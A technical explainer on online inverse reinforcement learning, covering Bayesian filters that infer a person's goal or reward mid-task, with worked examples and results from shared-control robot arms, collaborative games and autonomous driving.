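# Online inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a person's reward while they are still acting

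## The inference problem, with finished and unfinished trajectories

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the algorithm is given the behaviour, usually a person's, and infers the reward function. Stuart Russell posed the problem under this name in 1998, but control theorists had worked on essentially the same question since a 1964 paper by Rudolf Kalman, as Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers have since applied inverse reinforcement learning to navigation in Google Maps and to vehicles driving in heavy traffic.

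Most inverse reinforcement learning methods fit a reward to a set of finished trajectories, each a sequence of states and actions from the start of a task to its end. Online inverse reinforcement learning revises the estimate after every action, while the person is still acting. (Some authors use the same phrase for learning from a stream of finished trajectories, which is a different problem.) Anca Dragan's *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) uses driving as the motivating case. Some drivers are more aggressive than others and some are not paying attention, so an autonomous car has to estimate what a particular driver wants from the prefix, the part of the trajectory it has seen so far. If the car is merging, it needs that estimate before the merge is over.

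### States, rewards and a noisy chooser

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of a task that unfolds in steps. At each step the person is in a state s and takes an action a, which earns a reward r(s, a; θ). The task then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), regardless of earlier states and actions. The reward parameter θ is hidden and specifies what the person wants. It can be one item from a short list, such as the objects on a table that the person might be reaching for. It can also be a vector of weights on features of the task, so that r(s, a; θ) = θ · φ(s, a), where the features φ might include a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. In the simplest version of the problem, the observer knows everything about the process except θ.

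The worth of an action depends on what it makes possible later as well as on its immediate reward. The Q-value Q(s, a; θ) measures this worth as the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible, usually with a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards. Computing Q-values for a given θ requires solving the planning problem for that θ.

People do not always take the best action, and an observer who assumed that they did would throw out the true θ at the first slip. The standard remedy is the Boltzmann-rational observation model, in which every action has some chance and better actions have more:

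P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

The denominator sums over all actions a′ available in s. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly the person favours better actions. At β = 0 the choice is random. With two actions whose values differ by 1, the person picks the better one 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and almost always at β = 10.

### Learning from finished trajectories

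Bayes' rule turns this model of action given reward into a judgement about reward given action: the probability of θ after seeing the data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data under θ. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) applied the rule to reward functions in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They make two assumptions about the expert who supplies the data. The expert is trying to maximise total reward, and is not, for instance, exploring. The expert's policy is also stationary, which means that the choice of action depends on the current state and not on what happened before. Given the reward, the actions are then independent of one another, and the posterior for a data set D of state-action pairs is a product:

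P(θ | D) ∝ P(θ) × Π P(a | s, θ), with one factor for each pair (s, a) in D

In their version, θ is a list of rewards, one for each state. They gather the normalising factors into a constant and leave it out, since their algorithm needs only ratios of probabilities. The overall probability of the data can be dropped this way because it is the same for every θ, but the denominator in the Boltzmann formula can't, because it changes with θ. Later papers write that denominator out for every action.

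This posterior has no closed formula except in special cases, so most batch methods draw samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a procedure that moves through the space of rewards and visits each region in proportion to its probability. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, moves along a grid of reward vectors. It proposes a neighbouring vector, computes its Q-values, and accepts or rejects the move according to the ratio of the two posterior probabilities. Computing the Q-values takes the most work, because every new reward vector defines a new planning problem. PolicyWalk reduces this work by keeping the best policy for the current vector and updating it, with a few steps of planning, only when the new vector makes some other action better.

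Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) point out in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that planning may have to run thousands of times to compute Q-values from proposed rewards. Their sampler, ValueWalk, instead proposes Q-values and derives the reward from them, which takes a single application of the Bellman equation, r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)], where E averages over the next state.

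Both samplers were still in use in 2025. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) used them in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the learner asks for new demonstrations one at a time. At every step, they reran the sampler from scratch on all the demonstrations so far. Even small problems still take noticeable time. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) tried to sort 20 trajectories, each 20 steps long, by the two rewards behind them. Their planner makes 100 passes each time it computes Q-values for a candidate reward, and the run took 134 seconds on a 10-by-10 grid.

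The largest gain in scale comes from dropping the sampler. QVIRL (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a Gaussian distribution over Q-values by gradient descent. On 100 random 8-by-8 grids, its 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward 90 per cent of the time, as they should, compared with 52 per cent for an earlier method of the same family. It was the first Bayesian method to learn from raw pixels, on two Atari games. However, QVIRL trains on stored demonstrations, and a person in the middle of a task has not yet produced one.

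### One action at a time

An online observer keeps a belief bₜ(θ), the probability of each θ given everything seen before step t. The person then takes action aₜ in state sₜ, and the task moves to sₜ₊₁. By Bayes' rule the new belief is proportional to

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × P(aₜ | sₜ, θ) × bₜ(θ)

The first factor describes how the world responds to the action. It does not involve θ, so it multiplies every candidate by the same number and drops out when the belief is rescaled to sum to one. What remains is the recursive update:

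bₜ₊₁(θ) ∝ P(aₜ | sₜ, θ) bₜ(θ)

The observer can discard the action after the update, because the belief already contains all the information the action gave about θ. A procedure that computes the next belief from the previous belief and one new observation is called a filter.

Applying the update n times gives

bₙ(θ) ∝ P(aₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁, θ) × … × P(a₀ | s₀, θ) × b₀(θ)

With b₀ as the prior, this is the product in Ramachandran and Amir's posterior. Rescaling along the way doesn't change the result, because each rescaling divides every candidate's weight by the same number. So for a fixed θ and an observation model that scores single actions, online inference ends the trajectory with the same posterior as batch inference, and it also gives a posterior at every earlier step. The final belief from the first trajectory serves as the prior for the second.

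A small example has two candidate rewards, A and B, with even prior odds. In every state the person has two actions. Under A the first action is worth 1 more than the second, and under B it is worth 1 less. At β = 1 the person takes the first action with probability 0.73 if A is true and 0.27 if B is true. Each first action therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by the ratio of these probabilities, which is e (about 2.72), and each second action divides the odds by e.

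| Actions seen so far | Odds for A against B | Belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 |
| One that fits A | 2.72 | 0.73 |
| Two that fit A | 7.39 | 0.88 |
| Three that fit A | 20.1 | 0.95 |
| Three that fit A, then one that fits B | 7.39 | 0.88 |

The batch calculation gives the same belief. The four actions have probability 0.73³ × 0.27 = 0.105 under A and 0.27³ × 0.73 = 0.014 under B, and 0.105/(0.105 + 0.014) = 0.88. The speed of learning depends strongly on β. A single action would have taken the belief to 0.88 at β = 2, but only to 0.62 at β = 0.5. An observer who sets β too high becomes sure too fast, and one contrary action then moves the belief back just as far.

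For a short list of goals, this filter needs little enough computation to run unmodified. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) uses it to guess which target a user is steering a cursor towards. Its observation model scores each input by how far it deviates from the best direction to each target, which avoids planning. The paper sets β to 10 after calibration on 1,968 recorded cursor trajectories.

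The equality with the batch posterior holds only if θ is fixed. The more general method is the Bayes filter, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes in two steps. A prediction step adjusts the belief for possible changes in the hidden state, and a correction step multiplies in the likelihood of the new observation. The prediction step is unnecessary when θ is fixed, but it is needed if the person may change goals partway through. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) uses a matrix of switching probabilities to move some belief from each goal to the others before every observation. Older evidence then has less influence, and the final belief is about the current goal only.

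The update also requires the action probability to depend only on the visible state and θ. *More Than Irrational* (2025) studies agents with imperfect memory, whose actions depend on what they remember. The observer then has to sum over everything the agent might remember, and the number of terms grows with every step.

### Scoring an unfinished trajectory

Many methods in robotics start from a different observation model, one that scores whole trajectories:

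P(trajectory | θ) = exp(total reward of the trajectory under θ) / Z(θ)

The normaliser Z(θ) is the sum of the same exponential over every possible trajectory. The resulting model is the maximum entropy model of Brian Ziebart and colleagues, which Dragan uses as the general observation model for a robot watching a person. If the robot sees the full trajectory, the update is again Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

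The formula assigns no probability to a prefix. Researchers have tried scoring prefixes as if they were complete, using the reward so far in place of the total, but this leaves out the reward still to come. Suppose a person starts midway between two exits, 10 metres from each, and receives a reward of −1 for every metre walked. After 5 metres towards exit A, the reward so far is −5 whichever exit the person wants, so it contains no information about the goal. The two hypotheses differ in the remaining walk, which is 5 metres to A or 15 metres to B. The normaliser is also wrong, because Z(θ) sums over complete trajectories, not prefixes.

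The correct probability of a prefix adds up all the complete trajectories that begin with it:

P(prefix | θ) = ∫ P(prefix followed by future | θ) d(future)

For each θ, the observer has to consider every way the person might continue. For continuous motions, the integral over these continuations rarely has an exact solution, though Dragan and her co-authors found a good approximation for reaching movements.

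When the dynamics are deterministic, so that each action leads to one known next state, the integral has a neat form. Take a task of n steps without discounting, and fold β into the reward. Define "soft" values backwards from the end, with vₙ(s) = 0 and, for every earlier step,

qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a; θ) + vₜ₊₁(s′) and vₜ(s) = log Σₐ exp qₜ(s, a)

where s′ is the state that a leads to. These are ordinary planning equations with the maximum over actions replaced by a smoothed version of it. The soft-optimal policy takes action a with probability πₜ(a | s) = exp(qₜ(s, a) − vₜ(s)), which is the Boltzmann formula with q in place of Q.

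The quantity exp vₜ(s) turns out to be the sum, over all ways of finishing the task from s, of the exponential of the reward still to come. This is true at step n, where nothing is left to earn and the sum is 1. If it holds at step t + 1, then exp vₜ(s) = Σₐ exp r(s, a; θ) × exp vₜ₊₁(s′), which groups the futures by their first action and adds them all up, so it holds at step t too. It follows that Z(θ) = exp v₀(s₀). Summing the trajectory model over all completions of a prefix of t actions, with rewards r₀ to rₜ₋₁, then gives

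P(prefix | θ) = exp(r₀ + … + rₜ₋₁ + vₜ(sₜ) − v₀(s₀))

In the product of the soft-optimal probabilities of the same t actions, the factor for step k is exp(rₖ + vₖ₊₁(sₖ₊₁) − vₖ(sₖ)). Every intermediate v appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave the same expression. The two models therefore agree on every prefix. The recursive update with soft-optimal action probabilities already accounts for the possible futures, because the planner integrated over them when it computed v.

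Gleave and Toyer (2022) prove the result for complete trajectories in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It holds only for soft values, but Ramachandran and Amir's model uses ordinary ones. Suppose one action leads to a state with two equally good ways to finish, and another leads to a state with only one, which is just as good. The ordinary Q-values are equal, so the Boltzmann model gives each action probability 1/2. The trajectory model gives each of the three trajectories probability 1/3, so the first action has probability 2/3.

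The agreement breaks down when the dynamics involve chance. Gleave and Toyer use an example from Ziebart's thesis, in which an agent can take a long, safe path to a goal worth 1 or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The simple extension of the trajectory model multiplies the exponential of a trajectory's reward by the probability of its transitions. Without discounting, this gives the shortcut a probability of one third, as though the agent could choose the lucky outcome for a small penalty. The soft-optimal policy averages over outcomes before choosing an action and almost never takes the shortcut, so an observer should score actions rather than whole trajectories where chance matters.

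### Why the exact filter is slow

The update takes only one multiplication per candidate θ, but the likelihoods P(a | s, θ) are harder to compute. They depend on Q-values, so the observer has to solve a planning problem for each θ. If there are few candidates and the surroundings never change, the observer can solve these problems beforehand and look up the Q-values during the task. A car in traffic cannot do this, because the other cars move and the plans go out of date at every step.

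The denominator of the observation model is a second obstacle. With four possible actions, it is a sum of four terms. With a continuous action, such as a steering angle or a force on a robot arm, it is an integral over the range of possible values, and with whole trajectories it is an integral over all possible motions. It depends on θ, so it has to be recomputed for each candidate θ.

The number of candidates is another difficulty, because a weight vector has infinitely many possible values. The obvious remedy is a grid. With ten values per weight, the grid has 1,000 cells for three weights and ten billion for ten weights. At a millionth of a second per cell, far less than any planner needs, one update would take a thousandth of a second with three weights and nearly three hours with ten.

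The robot must also decide how to act on its belief. Stated in full, this problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden. In the Carnegie Mellon lecture *Sources of human feedback*, Andrea Bajcsy models a robot's interaction with a person this way, with θ as the hidden variable and the person's actions as observations. A solution is a policy that maps beliefs to robot actions. Dragan notes that this policy would best balance using what the robot knows with finding out more, but that such problems are intractable with continuous states and actions.

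QMDP, a common shortcut, chooses the robot action with the highest average Q-value over the belief. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (Tan and Xu, 2026) describes QMDP as efficient but open to substantial bias. It plans as if all uncertainty will vanish after the next step, so a robot using it never takes an action in order to learn.

### Standard approximations

Four general tools recur in the attempts to make the filter fast.

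A particle filter represents the belief by a limited number of weighted samples of θ, called particles. Tan and Xu describe the basic cycle, which is to move each particle according to the dynamics, reweight it by the probability of the new observation, and resample, which tends to duplicate likely particles and drop unlikely ones. The error shrinks as a power of the number of particles. The method can represent a belief of any shape and uses no computation on empty regions of the space, but every particle still needs its own plan. If θ is fixed, the particles never move, so after some rounds of resampling they are copies of a few early guesses. To counter this, practical versions add a little noise or use a more elaborate scheme, such as the nested particle filter in *More Than Irrational*.

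A Kalman filter stores only the mean and covariance of a Gaussian, which for ten weights takes 65 numbers instead of ten billion grid cells. The update is exact when the observation depends linearly on θ with Gaussian noise. Boltzmann choices don't meet these conditions, so inferring reward weights from them requires a nonlinear variant. The extended Kalman filter uses a linear approximation of the model at the current mean, while the unscented Kalman filter passes a few chosen points through the model and fits a Gaussian to the results. Because a Gaussian has only one peak, if the person could be heading for either the left or the right door, its mean may lie at the wall between them.

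The MAP estimate keeps only the most probable θ. This turns inference into optimisation, which remains feasible with many weights, but the estimate doesn't show how sure the observer is. In the example with rewards A and B, the MAP estimate is A after both one action and three, although the belief in A has risen from 0.73 to 0.95. Ramachandran and Amir add that the posterior over rewards typically has several peaks, so the highest one represents it less well than the mean does. They also prove that a policy optimal for the mean reward has the best expected value over the posterior, because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward. A robot that will learn nothing more about the reward can therefore act on the mean alone if only the average outcome matters.

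Laplace's method approximates the integrals. For an integral ∫ exp(f(x)) dx over k dimensions, it finds the point x* where f is largest and replaces f with a quadratic that matches its height and curvature there. The integrand becomes a Gaussian, and the integral becomes exp(f(x*)) × √((2π)ᵏ / |H|), where |H| is the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives of −f at x*. One optimisation thus replaces an integral over all possible motions. The approximation is good when most of the weight lies near a single best motion, but poor when the weight is split between two, such as when a person could pass an obstacle on either side.

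### Rewards that behaviour cannot separate

Even an exact filter may never settle on one θ, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir give an example with four states, in which the expert keeps returning to a state s₁ and takes an action there that leads at random to s₁, s₂ or s₃. A high reward at any of these three states would explain this behaviour, which is why they compute a distribution over rewards.

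Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer point out that rescaling a reward never changes which policy is optimal. Under the Boltzmann model, doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so an observer who does not know β cannot tell a person who cares a great deal from one who chooses carefully. Other differences between rewards do change the optimal policy, but perhaps only in states the person never visited.

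Under the recursive update, the odds between two candidates change only when the person takes an action to which the candidates give different probabilities. If two people walk down the same corridor to different rooms, the observer's belief about each should stay where it started until the corridor forks. There the observer only has to wait, but sometimes the person never takes an action that distinguishes the candidates. Katupilla and Lakshminath rewarded one group of simulated experts for being near blue objects and penalized them for being near red ones, but the randomly laid-out grid had no blue objects, so the experts only avoided red. No number of demonstrations on that grid could have revealed the weight on blue, and a robot that learned there would have only its prior to go on when it first met a blue object.

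## Inferring the goal of a reaching movement in shared control

In shared control, a person and a computer steer the same machine. For example, the person might move a robot arm with a joystick while software adjusts each command before the arm carries it out. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, trace the idea to systems that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed in the early 1970s, which observed an operator's inputs, inferred the intended task and acted on it. Assistive robots are now the most common application. A joystick usually has two or three axes and an arm has six or more joints, so the user must keep switching between modes that each control part of the motion. If the robot could estimate well which object the user wants, it could control much of the motion itself.

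For a reaching movement, the reward parameter θ is a single goal from a short list of objects within reach. The crudest estimate of θ is the object nearest to the robot's hand. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, call this guess amnesic because it ignores how the hand got to where it is. A hand on its way to a far object often passes close to a nearer one, and the guess is wrong until the far object becomes the closest.

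### A score for an unfinished reach

Dragan and Srinivasa use the maximum entropy model, with a cost such as length or effort in place of negative reward. Costs add up along the way, so the part already travelled comes out of the integral over possible futures:

P(prefix | θ) = exp(−C(prefix)) × ∫ exp(−C(future)) d(future) / ∫ exp(−C(trajectory)) d(trajectory)

The upper integral covers every motion from the current position to θ, and the lower one covers every motion from the start to θ. A planner can compute both exactly with soft values in a low-dimensional space, but this takes too long for a robot arm.

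By Laplace's method, each integral becomes the exponential of minus the lowest cost, times a width factor set by the curvature. If the cost is quadratic, such as the sum of squared velocities, its curvature is constant and the width factors drop out of the comparison between goals. Writing Jθ(s) for the cost-to-go from s, the score that remains is

P(prefix | θ) ∝ exp(Jθ(start) − C(prefix) − Jθ(now))

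The last two terms together give the lowest cost of any complete trajectory that begins with this prefix. The first term is the lowest cost of any trajectory. The exponent is therefore minus the extra cost the person has already incurred if θ is the goal, and each unit of extra cost divides the score by e.

Suppose two goals, A and B, are each 10 units from the start, and cost equals distance. The hand has travelled 6 units and is now 4.5 units from A and 8 units from B.

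| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal cost from the start | 10 | 10 |
| Cost so far | 6 | 6 |
| Cost-to-go | 4.5 | 8 |
| Extra cost | 0.5 | 4 |
| Score | 0.61 | 0.018 |
| Belief, from even prior odds | 0.97 | 0.03 |

A robot that scored only the prefix would give both goals exp(−6) and leave the belief in A at 0.5. The score must also include the optimal cost from the start, although that term cancels in this example. Without it, the score would always favour the goal with the lowest cost-to-go. If the cost is distance, that is the nearest goal, which is also the amnesic guess.

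The scale of the costs has the same effect as β. If length were measured in a unit ten times larger, the extra costs would be 0.05 and 0.4, and the belief in A would be only 0.59.

The score can also be updated at each step, as in a filter. Its logarithm changes by Jθ(before) − c − Jθ(after), which is the reduction in cost-to-go minus the cost c of the step. The log-probability of a soft-optimal action has the same form, with a soft value in place of the ordinary cost-to-go. Each update requires one new cost-to-go per goal, which takes no planning if it is computed from straight-line distance.

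### When the approximation fails

Laplace's method is inaccurate when a person can pass an obstacle on either side. Suppose an obstacle blocks the direct path to A, the routes around it have equal reward, and the path to B is clear. The integral in the denominator of A's score has two equal peaks, so approximating it around one of them gives half the true value. Once the hand has gone left, the integral in the numerator has only one peak. A's score is then twice its true value, because the approximation ignores the 50% chance that a person heading for A would have gone right.

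In the example, correcting this error would lower the odds for A from 33:1 to about 17:1, and the belief from 0.97 to 0.94. The same factor matters more early in a movement, when the evidence is weak. It would turn true odds of 3:4 for A into 3:2, making A wrongly appear the more likely goal. The factor grows in proportion to the number of routes of equal cost. An optimiser that settles on a poor route has a different effect: it overestimates the cost-to-go and so makes the goal seem less likely than it is.

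Jain and Argall (2019) point out in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* that many implementations use straight-line distance as the cost. Laplace's method does not strictly justify this. Sliding a point along a straight path leaves the path's length unchanged, so the cost has no curvature in that direction and the width factor is undefined. Distance is better understood as a rough measure of how much of a detour the person has taken.

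Dragan and Srinivasa found two more problems by changing the position of the object the user did not want in recorded movements. The first arises when one goal lies behind another. As long as the hand moves straight ahead, both goals have zero extra cost and the belief does not change. A small sideways deviation then adds more cost for the nearer goal than for the farther one, so the farther goal scores higher. They suggest a prior that gives the nearer goal a higher probability in such cases.

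The other problem is that people do not necessarily minimise path length. Some users moved one joint at a time to break the task into simpler parts, and others took different paths around obstacles. In one example, a user's curved path to the real target led the method to favour an object that the researchers had added afterwards. They caution that the user would have moved differently if the object had been there.

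### Tests with people at the controls

In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment, eight people steered a robot arm by moving their bodies in front of a sensor. Two objects were on the table, and the target was always the farther one. The researchers later ran the amnesic guess and the Laplace score, with squared velocity as the cost, at every point of the recorded movements. The Laplace score picked the right object for a significantly larger share of the path than the amnesic guess did. The set-up put the amnesic guess at a disadvantage, because it would almost always have been right if the target had been the nearer object. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that a fair mix of targets would raise its success rate by almost 50 percentage points, which would still leave it below the Laplace score's.

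Those users kept one goal throughout. When both goals are equally far from the start, as in the example, the Laplace score continues to favour A after the person turns towards B, until the hand is closer to B. Jain and Argall compared the Laplace score with a recursive filter that assumes the goal can change with probability 0.1 at each step. The filter combines the distance to each goal with the direction of the joystick input. Twelve novices used a joystick to control an arm with six degrees of freedom, and in some trials they changed goals partway.

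The Laplace score identified the goal earliest. When users changed their minds, however, it gave high probabilities to the wrong goal, and the recursive filter had a significantly better log-loss, a measure that penalizes confident errors. The two methods did not differ significantly in the share of time they were right. The same twelve people watched replays of an expert moving the arm and named the goal as soon as they could. The recursive filter was right more often than they were, partly because they preferred to say they were not sure.

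These samples are small but typical of the field. Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that the median user study had 10 participants, excluding informal tests with fewer than two participants.

### Helping before the goal is clear

Shared-control systems commonly use the belief to blend the user's command with the command that would take the arm to the most probable goal. Dragan and Srinivasa compared a timid blend, which never takes full control, with an aggressive one that takes over once its confidence passes a threshold. Tasks in which the robot pursued the wrong goal took 30 seconds longer on average. They estimate from their data that the aggressive blend saves time only if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16 per cent of cases.

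That is a reason to wait until the belief is strong, but the wait can take up most of the task. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), people steered a fork towards one of several bites of food on a plate. A method that waited for a confident prediction took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold, and it helped for only 31 per cent of the time.

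Javdani and colleagues instead use the QMDP shortcut, in which the robot chooses actions using its whole belief about the user's goal. If the hand is directly between two goals, no action helps with both, so the robot does not assist. If both goals lie ahead, the robot moves forward, which helps whichever one the user wants. The researchers consider it an advantage that a robot using QMDP never acts to gather information, because it will not work against the user to do so. In tests on grasping and feeding, users reached their goals faster and with less joystick input than with a method that predicted the goal before assisting. They preferred QMDP for feeding but had no clear preference between the methods for grasping, which was easier.

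### Anticipating a partner's next task

A robot that works beside a person also needs to infer the person's goals so that the two don't do the same job. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016) studied this in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, using an online game based on the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest route through a set of places. A person and a virtual robot had to clear five or six locations as quickly as possible. Either could clear some locations alone, but others needed both at once, and the two could not communicate.

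Every robot began with the best joint plan. The fixed robot kept to its part unless the plan became unworkable. The reactive robot replanned whenever the person reached a location, and the predictive robot replanned while the person was still on the way. For half of the participants, the predictive robot was an "oracle" that received the person's choice directly. For the other half, it inferred the choice from the avatar's movement with a Boltzmann filter, which scores each new position by its value. This value falls with distance from the candidate location. The robot then planned for only the most probable location.

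Liu and colleagues recruited 234 participants and analysed data from 196, excluding those who failed attention checks and six affected by an error. Each person played 45 rounds, 15 with each of three robots. The researchers measured completion time, the number of solo locations that the robot cleared (out of 39 in the whole experiment), and average ratings on a seven-point scale for qualities such as trust and fluency.

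| Comparison | Time per round | Locations cleared by the robot | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive against fixed | 0.52 s faster | 1.2 more | 0.72 higher |
| Predictive with inference against reactive | 0.47 s faster | 4.0 more | 0.91 higher |
| Predictive with oracle against reactive | 0.69 s faster | 2.3 more | 1.44 higher |

All these differences were statistically significant. Participants also preferred the predictive robots, and the preference grew with experience. The inferring robot inferred the wrong goal at about 27 per cent of time steps, and at up to 41 per cent on the hardest layout, yet it achieved about two thirds of the oracle's time saving. It could correct a wrong guess at the next step, before it had lost much time. It also cleared more locations than the oracle, possibly because a wrong guess sometimes sent it to a location that the person would otherwise have cleared.

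We can learn little about real human movement from the error rate, because participants only clicked on a location and the avatar then followed a preset curve that veered to one side before correcting course. The researchers chose this curve because the filter would have inferred the goal almost immediately from a straight path. They also selected layouts on which they expected the reactive and predictive robots to perform differently, though they did not always expect the predictive robot to do better.

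### Training belief and assistance together

The cursor system in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* gives a better idea of how quickly a goal filter can identify a person's target from real human input. Its observation model gives a weight of 0.7 to the angle between the user's input and the direct line to a target, and 0.3 to the error in the input's size. On 194 held-out trajectories, the most probable target was correct 74.6 per cent of the time after a quarter of the path, 91.2 per cent after half and 98.7 per cent after three quarters. If Dragan and Srinivasa's 16 per cent limit applied to this task, aggressive help would become worthwhile between a quarter and half of the way along the path.

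The BRACE system uses a neural network, rather than a fixed threshold, to set an automatic controller's share of control. The network receives the whole belief and the positions of goals and obstacles. Reinforcement learning trains it to reach the goal, avoid collisions and intervene no more than necessary. Joint training also uses this reward to adjust the filter's parameters. The training objective begins with the accuracy of the inferred goal and gradually puts more weight on the success of the assistance.

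Some errors in the belief do more damage than others, which is the reason for joint training. A filter trained only to fit trajectories can be well calibrated on average and still produce a belief that is too uncertain in a narrow passage, where the user needs help most. The paper compares a frozen filter with two forms of joint training.

| Training | Success | Time | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
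| Pretrained filter, then frozen | 81.5% | 4.13 s | 0.64 |
| Joint training from scratch | 90.7% | 3.49 s | 0.71 |
| Pretrained filter, then joint training | 94.9% | 3.08 s | 0.77 |

Joint training therefore raised the success rate by 13.4 percentage points over that of the pretrained filter. The drawback is that the resulting belief is partly a control signal. Training rewards shifting probability towards one goal if this improves assistance, whether or not it makes the belief more accurate, so another program should not use the values as if they were calibrated probabilities.

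Keeping the whole belief also improved success rates. In a maze with 15 goals, BRACE outperformed methods that used only the MAP estimate by 1.1 percentage points when uncertainty was low and 4.3 when it was high. In a study with 12 people using a game controller, participants reached the target in 98.3 per cent of trials with BRACE, compared with 72.1 per cent unaided and 92.5 per cent with the best earlier automatic method. The robot-arm tests used simulated users. A belief update takes about 3 milliseconds, and the computation required grows in proportion to the number of goals.

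### Goals outside a fixed list

Bayes' rule cannot give probability to a goal that is missing from the list of candidates. The probabilities must sum to one, so the missing goal's share goes to whichever wrong goals fit the movement best. A short list is reasonable when the user is reaching for one of a few cups on a table. In a kitchen, the user might want to open the oven, wipe a plate or pour coffee, and the sensible options change after every step.

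Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, use a particle filter in which each particle is a candidate goal and a language model supplies new ones. The model takes a description of the scene and a history of the goals the user has completed or rejected, and proposes many goals in parallel. Each goal consists of an action and an object, such as "open" and "oven". The system groups proposals with the same meaning, treats a proposal as unique if it is alone in its group, and uses the Good–Turing estimator to decide when it has enough. If f of the n proposals so far are unique, the estimated chance that the next proposal will repeat an earlier one is 1 − f/n. The system stops when this reaches 0.95, as it would with 40 proposals of which two are unique. It then discards the unique proposals and gives every other goal a starting weight proportional to the number of times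 the model proposed it.

The user's joystick movements then change the weights. For each goal, the robot computes the action it would take to help and multiplies the goal's weight by exp(β × (cosine + 1)). The cosine measures how closely the user's input, averaged over one second, matches the direction of that action. The action doesn't always point straight at the object. To help open an oven, for example, the robot also pulls the door once the gripper is on it.

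Two mechanisms let the goal change. First, the language model keeps proposing new sets of goals while the user moves, so "put food in the oven" can appear once the door is open. The initial weights in each new set come from how often the model proposed each goal, so earlier movements affect them only through the history of goals, whereas an ordinary particle filter would carry over the old weights. Second, the system caps every weight at 0.95. With two goals, this limits the odds to 19 to 1, and at β = 1, two inputs straight towards the other goal and away from the favourite would reverse them. Without a cap, a long movement towards one goal could build up odds that take just as long to undo.

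The robot helps only when one goal's weight exceeds 0.8, and its command makes up a tenth of the blend, so the user can always override it. If the user's input points away from the helpful action for every goal, the robot selects none of them and returns full control to the user. This partly handles the case where the user's goal is missing from the robot's set, but it doesn't rule out a wrong goal that lies in the same direction as the right one.

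Fu and colleagues tested the particle filter with 12 people on tabletop tasks, against plain joystick control and two recent systems, SAPS and CASPER. SAPS users stated their goals aloud. Like the particle filter, CASPER infers the user's goal, but it uses a large pretrained model and automates the whole skill once it has chosen a goal. On tasks for which the robot already had relevant skills, the particle filter had a higher success rate and a shorter total time than either SAPS or CASPER. CASPER often inferred the wrong task, and users had to override it until it found the right one. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred the particle filter.

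Success rates and completion times were similar to those with plain joystick control, but people spent less time steering. On new tasks, the robot began with no skills, so users had to steer through the whole first attempt. The language model then wrote code for each skill from the recorded movements. By the third attempt every user succeeded, compared with about 67 per cent for SAPS.

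## Inferring another driver's style on the road

An autonomous car that is about to merge has to revise its estimate of the reward of the driver in the next lane within a fraction of a second, because the gap between the cars changes by metres every second. That driver may not have noticed the car, whereas someone steering a robot arm wants its help and usually waits for it. In this setting, θ is a vector of weights on driving features, such as speed, position in the lane and distance from other cars.

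*Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) makes the inference fast by reducing θ to a choice between a few driving styles. It also lets the car choose some manoeuvres in order to learn the other driver's style from their reaction. Javdani and colleagues considered it a good thing that their shared-control robot never chose actions to gather information.

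### From a vector of weights to two styles

Sadigh and colleagues built their models of driving style before the car had to infer how anyone was driving. They used an offline inverse reinforcement learning method to fit reward weights to trajectories that people had driven in a simulator, among autonomous cars on precomputed routes. The features cover extreme steering or acceleration, the edges of the road, the centre of the lane, speed, and closeness to other vehicles. The fitted weights describe one generic driver. The researchers then made two styles from them by hand, an attentive one with a high weight on avoiding collisions and a distracted one with a lower weight.

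On the road, the car keeps a belief over the styles only. Its update is the recursive one, with the car's own action added to the things the driver responds to:

bₜ₊₁(θ) ∝ P(u_H | x, u_R, θ) bₜ(θ)

Here x contains the positions, headings and speeds of both cars, u_H is the driver's steering and acceleration, and u_R is the autonomous car's. With two styles, each update needs two predictions of what the driver would do, no matter how many features the reward has.

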